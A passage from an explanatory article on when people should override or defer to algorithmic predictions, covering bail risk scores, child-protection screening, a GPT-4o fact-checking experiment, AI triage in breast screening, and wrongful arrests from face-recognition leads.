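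The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5 per cent when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. When the judge saw the recommendation and overrode it, the decision was usually more lenient, with a signature bond replacing cash bail in 162 of the 232 overrides.

The trial's design avoids the selective labels problem when it compares the judge with and without the score. An error is either a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves or cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Let p be the share of arrestees who would misbehave if given a signature bond. Let F be the share who receive one and misbehave, and T the share who receive one and behave. The researchers can observe F and T. The people given cash bail unnecessarily are all those who would have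 behaved, minus those who received a signature bond and did behave, or (1 − p) − T. Therefore

error rate = F + (1 − p) − T.

Nobody knows p, but because of the random assignment it is the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. It disappears when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other:

change in error rate = (F₁ − F₀) − (T₁ − T₀),

where 1 marks the cases with the score and 0 those without. If showing the score led to two fewer misbehaving releases and two more successful ones per 100 cases, the judge would be making four fewer errors per 100, whatever the value of p.

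The score didn't significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The trial never used the PSA alone to decide cases, so that comparison is less direct. Where the judge and the PSA agree, they are equally accurate. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the arrestee's behaviour shows which was right. It can't show this where the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, which happened in 9 per cent of the cases decided without the score. For these cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Across that whole range, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and the difference was especially large for non-white arrestees.

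Whether this makes the judge better than the PSA depends on how bad each error is. When the outcome is a missed court date, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the order need only be 0.35 times as bad as the offence. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the PSA never comes out clearly ahead.

The researchers gave the same recorded facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. We can infer little from this about what a model trained on local outcomes could do. The study Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 also still used interim data, which cover only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial.

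### Why the bail studies disagree

One study suggests that limiting most judges' overrides would help courts, while the other suggests that relying on the score alone would make a court's decisions worse. The findings may conflict partly because the Dane County trial had only one judge. If roughly one judge in ten overrides well, that judge could be one of them, and the trial can't show how typical the judge is.

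The algorithms also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on many past cases to predict misconduct, while the PSA is a simple points table. A person with information the algorithm lacks can more easily improve on a weak prediction than on a strong one.

The threshold is probably just as important. The county's recommendation comes from a formula that combines the PSA's three scores with other considerations, including how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, although only 5 per cent of arrestees were recorded as committing a new violent crime. Some of those given cash bail might have committed one if released without it, but most of the recommendations would still count as errors if the aim was to prevent violent crime, however well the PSA ranked people by risk. The judge imposed cash bail less often and so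 made fewer errors of this kind. The county could get some of the same benefit by changing the formula, without a better prediction or a judge who knew more.

No study has yet separated these explanations. That would require several judges to use the same tool at several thresholds, with what each judge sees assigned at random.

### Child protection and racial disparities

Child-protection workers have shown that they can recognise some of a machine's mistakes. Hotline workers decide whether a report about a child deserves an investigation, and some see a risk score first. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a tool that sometimes displayed an erroneous score. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override needed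 a supervisor's approval.

Erroneous scores make a useful test because researchers can tell that a score is wrong without knowing what later happened to the child. But the test covers only one kind of mistake. A worker who notices when a score doesn't fit the family's file may have no advantage over the machine when it has used the file correctly and the prediction is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues also describe research by Cheng and colleagues (2022) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 per cent. These figures don't show whether the workers were also more accurate. If the records exaggerate the risk in Black families, for instance because officials have watched those families more closely,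 a smaller gap probably means better decisions. If the records don't exaggerate the risk, some of the reduction may have come from leaving children at risk.

In some courts, judges have overridden risk tools in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. A Kentucky reform tied recommended bail decisions to defendants' risk scores, and a 2019 study by Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures from Virginia's sentencing tool were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. An office therefore can't count on human review to correct a tool's racial disparities, and needs to compare the tool's recommendations with its own staff's decisions.

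### Two scores for the same applicant

People can also go wrong by following a score too readily. Lee and colleagues tested for this in a field experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on the model. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

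Among the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Larger differences between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects.

The experiment can rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers clearly didn't let the score decide for them, but it may still have had a smaller influence that would matter to applicants.

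The experiment also can't show that the officers chose well, because selective admissions have no agreed right answer and the models were predicting the university's own past choices. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have given the score little weight, or may have taken it seriously but treated small differences as unimportant, and either would produce the same result.

The score may have had so little effect because the university presented it as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone. A recommendation to act in a certain way can have more influence. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.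 These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who followed a recommendation may expect less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge can therefore follow a recommendation without finding the prediction behind it any more convincing.

### Which overrides help

Angelova and colleagues find suggestive evidence that the better judges in the bail study relied more on relevant private information than the weaker judges did, and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers looked for these differences by collecting further details from case reports, such as where defendants lived and whether the alleged offence had aggravating circumstances. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or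 a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address barely predicted misconduct.

An out-of-state address can seem like a good reason to overrule a prediction because it is a concrete fact about the defendant and offers a plausible explanation for why he might not return to court. People can discover that it is a weak reason only by checking how defendants with such addresses behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar problem with the current charge. Judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants arrested for something minor and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing a serious charge. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their general approach consistently.

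Giving people the power to intervene doesn't ensure that they override well. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The hotline workers handled erroneous scores better, perhaps because they knew the work and could compare the score with a detailed report. But experience alone can't explain the difference, since the weaker bail judges were also professionals.

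People sometimes overrule a prediction for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In Virginia, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. They may have accepted that young people reoffend more often and still thought that youth was a reason for a shorter sentence. Whether this leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence. It counts as one in a study that measures only reoffending, and it may have contributed to the tool's failure to improve public safety as expected.

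Other overrides depend on what an office has available. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They reconstructed the usual placement rule from past decisions and looked at when caseworkers departed from it. Caseworkers departed from the rule in favour of a service more often after people had left that service and freed places. Departures were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year, which may simply reflect staffing and intake schedules.

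Pokharel and colleagues compare this pattern with a model in which a caseworker has a limited number of overrides. She should use one only if the benefit to the current household exceeds the value of saving it for a later case. With one override left and two cases to go, she should use it on the first if the gain is at least the average gain she can expect from the second. If most gains are modest but a few are very large, as when housing would avert an immediate danger, she should save her overrides for those. Her manager therefore can't tell from a low override rate alone whether she is saving her overrides for the households that need them most or has stopped looking for errors.

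## Which cases should still go to a person?

The caseworkers in St. Louis chose for themselves when to depart from the usual rule. An office can instead decide beforehand which cases people will see, and let the machine decide the rest. Very few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled tested this, since a person nearly always made the final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out which cases should go to people and tests the answer in an experiment.

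### Comparing person and machine at each score

Suppose a machine gives each case a probability, x, that the correct answer is yes. The probabilities are calibrated, which means that 70 per cent of the cases given 0.70 are yes. An office that follows the machine answers yes when x is above a half and no when it is below. Its chance of being right is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, which is 95 per cent when x is 0.95 or 0.05, but only 50 per cent when x is 0.50.

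Agarwal and colleagues write V(x) for the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing x and making her own enquiries. To get as many cases right as possible, the office should give her a case if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and let the machine decide if V(x) is lower.

Confident predictions, meaning those near 0 or 1, are the hardest for a person to improve on. Suppose an official ignores the prediction and relies on her own enquiries, which give the right answer 80 per cent of the time. In 100 cases at 0.95, the machine gets 95 right. She corrects 4 of its 5 mistakes but gets 19 of the other 95 cases wrong, so she gets only 80 right. In 100 cases at 0.50, she also gets 80 right, while the machine gets 50. A real official gives the prediction some weight, but if she gives it too little, she will still make the results at 0.95 less accurate.

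Someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the machine, because she would override its prediction only when her own evidence was strong enough. Automating her decisions could save her time but could not make them more accurate.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. If an office mixes equal numbers of cases at 0.50 and 0.90 and shows her a probability of 0.70 for each, she should be as accurate as she would be on cases that all score 0.70. On this assumption, researchers can measure V(x) once and then calculate how other policies would perform without trying each one.

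### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65 per cent of the statements were true. For each one, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, made without internet access, and could click a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy, and they learned the right answer after each statement.

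In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. These averages are similar, but the scores behind them differ widely.

| Probability shown | Accuracy of following the machine | Estimated accuracy of a person who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
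| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the machine when the probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The researchers used these estimates to forecast how accurate different policies would be. In September 2024 they checked the forecasts on 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. In the last column of the table, any statement the machine decided counts as zero seconds.

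| Policy | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without a prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest without a prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
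| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy beat the machine alone by 1.6 percentage points, so people contributed to the result. It also beat the policy of showing people every prediction and letting them decide, by 2.6 points and with less than half the human time. But once the machine decided the cases where its predictions were confident, showing people its predictions for the rest added only 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A prediction near 0.50 gives a person little information, and the more informative predictions were for cases that people no longer saw.

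Asking people for their opinions and letting a formula make the decision would not have helped much either. The most accurate formula the researchers found for combining each participant's stated probability with GPT-4o's reached 75.3 per cent accuracy.

The forecasts were close, but people without predictions did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because the statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also slightly easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption that only the displayed probability matters.

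Participants lost accuracy on confident predictions because they trusted themselves too much. Twenty-nine per cent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16 per cent of those they rated as certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the prediction. An earlier study that Agarwal also worked on found that professional radiologists judged their own information well but gave the machine's too little weight. An office that wants its staff to use predictions better would therefore need to find out which mistake they make.

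Automating by score can also miss exceptions that a person would recognise at once, because V(x) is an average over all the cases with the same x. Among 100 files with a 0.97 probability of fraud, one may contain the letter about the namesake's wages. If an official who reads all 100 makes more mistakes than she corrects, the machine decides them all under the rule, and nobody opens the letter. The office can catch some of these exceptions by letting claimants ask for a person to review their case, but only if the claimants know what has gone wrong.

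### What a better model changes

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the office replaced it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026 that could search the web. They gathered Sol's predictions for 5,000 of the statements and combined them with the V(x) they had measured in July 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
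| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but the best division of cases between people and the machine would be only about 0.4 points more accurate than full automation, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. Most of the statements left to people would be near the edges of the range in which they do better than the machine, where their advantage is small. For every 100 statements they checked, people would add roughly three correct answers, down from five with GPT-4o. A rule that a person must always decide raises accuracy slightly above that of the machine alone with GPT-4o, but lowers it by 3.4 points with Sol.

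These figures are an extrapolation on one task with lay participants, none of whom saw a prediction from Sol. The participants in 2024 could search Google and GPT-4o could not, so part of what they added was probably information that Sol can find itself. If so, the estimate of what people would add to Sol is too high. But professional fact-checkers might add more than the paid volunteers did. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

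### Why people look less carefully

A prediction can affect a person's work before she decides how far to trust it. If she accepts the machine's output without enough checking, she shows automation bias. Economists call it effort crowd-out when she gathers less information because the machine has already supplied an answer. The fact-checkers showed effort crowd-out but not automation bias. They gave confident predictions too little weight, yet spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true was 1 than when the estimate was 0.50.

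Seeing the prediction made participants' own information only slightly worse. For statements that GPT-4o rated below 0.25, it reduced the chance that a participant's own information pointed to the right answer by 2.7 percentage points. Across all statements, the reduction was about 0.1 percentage points. It also makes sense to spend less time on a case that the machine has almost certainly got right, unless the office is paying for an independent second look.

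In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) found a larger effect among professionals. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, with AI recommendations of differing quality. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills. A Harvard summary reports that recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Agarwal and colleagues report that the more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40 per cent, and that overall accuracy was higher with the less precise one.

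The comparison between two groups of recruiters leaves out a third option, which is to use the better AI with no recruiter. Collins raises this possibility by asking whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. If the better AI alone chooses more accurately than an alert recruiter with the worse one, the employer should automate those choices. Buying weaker software to keep recruiters alert makes sense only if their extra attention is worth more than the accuracy the employer gives up.

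Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse when an organisation might accept that trade. In their model, the machine's choices are closer than the person's to what the organisation wants, but the organisation may also need the person to put effort into finding out what each option is worth. When it wants that effort, it is more likely to let the person decide, to invest less in the machine's reliability, and to adopt a machine that may be biased. For example, an official has good reason to spend an hour on phone calls if she expects them to change the outcome in one file out of three, but she may stop making them if the machine improves until they would change only one in fifty.

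The fact-checking experiment is a reason not to apply this advice everywhere. Showing people more precise predictions reduced their effort, but the benefit of the information outweighed the loss. Selective automation also removes much of the temptation to make less effort, because people see only the cases where the machine has no strong answer to copy.

### Checking as a choice

A person who checks less may simply be responding to what checking costs her. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to a machine unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If she checks with effort s, she finds an existing error with probability φ(s) and then redoes the task. Her chance of success after handing it over is

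p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w,

where p_a is the machine's success rate and p_w is her own. Each additional bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. She chooses the option that is best for her, taking account of her effort, and her employer might have preferred another.

In the paper's illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She succeeds 75 per cent of the time on her own, and the machine 65 per cent. Suppose doing the task herself takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1.3, and she is so poor at spotting the machine's errors that checking is never worthwhile. Doing the task is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.3 = 3.20 to her, and handing it over unchecked is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.10, so she does it herself.

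Suppose the machine's success rate now rises to 66 per cent. Handing over a task unchecked becomes worth 3.24, so she hands over everything. The slight improvement in the machine lowers her success rate from 75 to 66 per cent. This happens if her checking ability, α, is 0.1 in the paper's formula for finding errors, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). A colleague with an α of 1 would hand over the same tasks but check them, and would succeed about 81 per cent of the time.

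An employer who tested the machine only with the colleague would therefore misjudge its effect on the whole office. Increasing the weaker checker's loss from a failure can help. If she lost 12 instead of 6, she would go back to doing the work herself. But Huang and colleagues find that stronger incentives do not always leave the institution better off. The worker in their model also makes no psychological errors, so training her to resist automation bias would change nothing. She would need an easier or better way to check.

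### The second radiologist

Breast screening offers large-scale evidence on whether a second expert is still necessary. In some European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) point out that this doubles the labour even though the vast majority of examinations are negative, and that many regions are short of breast radiologists.

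The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to use fewer readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual double reading without AI or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

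Cancer is so rare that even a score of 10 is far from a confident prediction of it, so bringing in more people for the most extreme score is consistent with the fact-checking rule. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI group needed 44 per cent less reading. If we count two readings for every examination in the usual system, the AI group had about 1,120 readings per 1,000 examinations, so roughly 120 had a second reader. About 8 women in 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer at screening or in the following two years. Even if all 8 had been among those 120, fewer than 7 per cent of the 120 would have had cancer.

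The fact-checking rule treats both errors as equally bad, so a machine following it would clear every one of those women. But a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold for recalling a woman is 1/20, or 0.05. The highest-scoring examinations are closest to that threshold, so a person's judgment is most likely to change which decision is right in those cases. The same applies to the benefit office's 500 flagged files, of which 16 per cent are fraudulent. They are almost clear-cut if the office treats both errors as equally bad, but close to the threshold if it considers a missed fraud about five times as bad as a wrongly stopped payment.

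Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round. The table's counts of women and cancers come from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

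| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as it was designed to do, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

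That result is also relevant to automation bias, because a radiologist reading alone might look less carefully at an examination that the software has scored as low risk. If this had happened often enough to matter, and nothing else had made up for it, more cancers should have emerged over the next two years. The trial cannot rule out a modest effect, especially as the software's marks may have hidden it by helping radiologists find other cancers. For the same reason, we cannot tell how much of the improvement in detection came from the marks and how much from choosing which examinations to read twice.

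The AI group's higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Some of the difference may be luck, and some may be cancers that later screening will find in the other group. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. If we left out all 65, the AI group's sensitivity would be 77 per cent.

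In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers overdiagnosis the less likely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89. But small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too, and the trial has not yet shown whether finding them earlier saves lives.

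On this evidence, a second radiologist is largely redundant for examinations that the software scores from 1 to 9, if the first has the software's help. At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial. Gommers said in a statement that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI" (quoted in The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss cancers that these radiologists found.

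Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian study that applied an AI model retrospectively to 30,724 examinations. The study estimated that using the model to choose what radiologists read could reduce their reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. Removing one of two readers can save at most 50 per cent, so a 70 per cent saving means that many examinations would have no human reader. Because the model was not used to make these choices in practice, the study cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the riskier examinations.

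Other programmes have used AI as an additional reader instead. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the radiologists' first judgments independent of the AI. The researchers found it superior to conventional reading, but both radiologists still have to read every examination.

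### Has anyone lost the skill?

People who rely on a machine for long enough might become worse at doing the work without it. To measure this, researchers need to test the same people without the machine before and after a period of using it. MASAI's published results cover cancers, false alarms and workload, but not how well the radiologists would now read without AI.

A recruiter who pays less attention while reviewing 44 résumés with AI recommendations, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, may judge just as well as before once the recommendations are gone. People sometimes cite the experiment as evidence of lost skill, though. Collins quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick that describes recruiters with high-quality AI as becoming "less skilled in their own judgment".

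The fact-checking experiment gives limited evidence about the short-term effects of working with predictions. Participants worked under the five policies in random order, so many judged statements without a prediction after working with one. The differences between policies were much the same when the analysis included only each person's first policy. A few minutes with the predictions therefore had no obvious effect on how well people worked without them. The experiment did not test longer use, and a radiologist may use such software for years.

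## What happens to a criminal investigation that starts from a machine's lead?

A radiologist who reads a mammogram after software has scored it examines the same image the software did. A detective who receives a name from face-recognition software, however, is usually supposed to find other evidence before arresting anyone, because most American police agencies treat the match only as a lead. How much the detective adds depends on where that other evidence comes from.

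### From a photograph to a name

Clare Garvie, who trains defence lawyers on the technology, describes the steps of a search in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), an article for NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. A search starts from a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. Officers may have several frames to choose from, and the United States has no national minimum standard for image quality. Some police forces have searched with sketches, and New York's has submitted photographs of celebrities who resembled the suspect. Officers can also edit the image, and in some investigations they have pasted another person's eyes over closed ones or replaced an open mouth with the lower half of a face from the internet.

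The software turns the face into a mathematical template and compares it with the templates of photographs in a database, such as mug shots or driving-licence pictures. It returns a ranked list of candidates, which may be empty or run to hundreds, often with a score for each. An analyst then compares the faces and decides which candidate, if any, to name. Garvie considers this step perhaps the riskiest. People are very poor at matching photographs of strangers, experienced officers are no better at it than anyone else, and the software has already removed the faces that clearly differ. The ranking can also mislead analysts. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a study in which fingerprint examiners made more false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list.

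A score measures how alike two images are, so a high one does not mean that the candidate is probably the culprit. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph is there in 60 of every 100 searches and the analyst picks out the culprit in 50 of those 60. If the analyst names somebody every time, half the leads are wrong. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests on clear photographs, but an expert at New York University told the Post that there had been no independent test of how police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

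The detective receives the analyst's choice in a lead report. The Michigan State Police starts its reports with a warning, in capitals, that the document is not a positive identification. It adds that the match is not probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need for an arrest, and that further investigation is needed.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

The lead report on Robert Williams carried that warning. His arrest in Detroit was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation that helped represent him. The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives his side of the case. The city later settled without admitting liability.

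In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above in poor light. Five months later, a detective sent a still from the video to the state police for a face-recognition search. According to the Post, the software returned hundreds of photographs, and a trained state examiner picked out Williams. She later testified that she had been impressed by the match in his facial hair, lips and cheeks.

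The photograph she chose came from an expired driving licence. The state also held a newer licence photograph of Williams, which had not come up as a likely match. That was a reason for doubt, because if Williams had been the right man, there was a good chance the search would have returned both photographs.

A second detective took over the case in May 2019. He tried to show photographs to the shop's employees, including a salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but failed. He then turned to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the same video. A colleague told her that the software had already found a match. She compared a still from the video with six photographs and picked Williams, while both detectives stood close by.

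The detective requested an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition had produced a "hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but he did not mention that she was not an eyewitness or that the image was blurry. He had not checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. The detective also believed the thief had stolen from other shops. Police had a number plate from those thefts, and the plate had no connection to Williams.

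The request was approved by a sergeant with no investigative experience, then by a prosecutor and a magistrate who had not received the video. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, the officers questioning him realised he was the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

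Many people were involved between the search and the arrest, but none of them added a fact linking Williams to the theft. The contractor's judgment came closest to a check. A person who looks at the same image as a machine can sometimes see what it missed, as the radiologists did with the chest X-rays, but the contractor already knew about the match when she looked.

### Why a witness may pick an innocent lookalike

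A real eyewitness would have been better than the contractor, but might still have picked Williams. Suppose a lead has an even chance of being right, as in the invented example of 100 searches. The odds of guilt are then 1 to 1, and each new piece of evidence multiplies them by

chance of this evidence if the suspect is guilty / chance of this evidence if the suspect is innocent.

If a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. A suspect who was 50 per cent likely to be guilty before the pick is 86 per cent likely to be guilty after it.

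An innocent person found by a face search is likely to resemble the culprit more than an ordinary innocent suspect would, because the software selects for resemblance. Suppose a witness picks such a lookalike 40 per cent of the time. The same pick then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the probability to 60 per cent. The table compares these results with those for other evidence the police might find, using illustrative numbers throughout.

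| Evidence | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Probability of guilt, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a suspect found without a face search | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Witness picks a suspect found by a face search | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Witness does not pick a suspect found by a face search | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Phone records place the suspect near the scene | 80% | 2% | 98% |
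| Number-plate cameras near the scene show no trace of the suspect's car | 50% | 99% | 34% |

The software and the witness can both make the same mistake for the same reason, even if the witness is honest and the officers follow every rule. The psychologist Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that putting a suspect found by AI into a lineup may effectively "trick" the witness. The other people in a lineup, known as fillers, protect an innocent suspect when a mistaken witness is as likely to pick any one of them as to pick him. They protect him much less if he looks far more like the culprit than they do. Police could look for fillers who resemble the culprit just as closely, but a witness would then also find it harder to recognise a guilty suspect.

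Asking more witnesses does not solve the problem. If two witnesses each pick the lookalike, each pick should multiply the odds by 1.5, which gives a probability of 69 per cent. A detective who treated both picks as ordinary evidence would multiply the odds by 6 each time and arrive at 97 per cent. Even the 69 per cent figure assumes that the two witnesses' mistakes have nothing in common beyond the suspect's resemblance to the culprit.

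Evidence usefully corroborates a facial recognition match if an innocent lookalike is no more likely to fit it than any other innocent person. Looking like the culprit doesn't make someone more likely to have left fingerprints at the scene or used a phone nearby. A second analyst, or a detective who compares the photographs, only judges the same resemblance again. Other facts may only seem independent. For example, if the database contains only mug shots, the suspect's arrest record is no evidence that the lead is right, because everyone in the database has been arrested.

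Police can rely on a lineup even when better evidence points the other way, as they did in the case of Robert Dillon in Florida. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and a facial recognition search with those pictures returned Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a 93 per cent match. According to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), a restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant.

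But an employee had described the man as a regular customer, and number-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's car in the area. On the table's figures, the witness's pick and the missing car together would reduce an even chance of guilt to 43 per cent. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) lists other checks that the lawsuit says police never made. The man was collecting food that someone had ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account and a payment record that could have identified him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Dillon's lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day.

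### How often police stop at the match

To find out how common such arrests are, The Washington Post used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which a match had led to an arrest, and 23 departments' records were detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of those 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

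The result counts departments, and a department may have done this once or many times, so it does not mean that two-thirds of arrests lacked such evidence. The 23 departments are also not a random sample. They kept detailed records and were willing to share them, and departments that keep worse records may also investigate less carefully.

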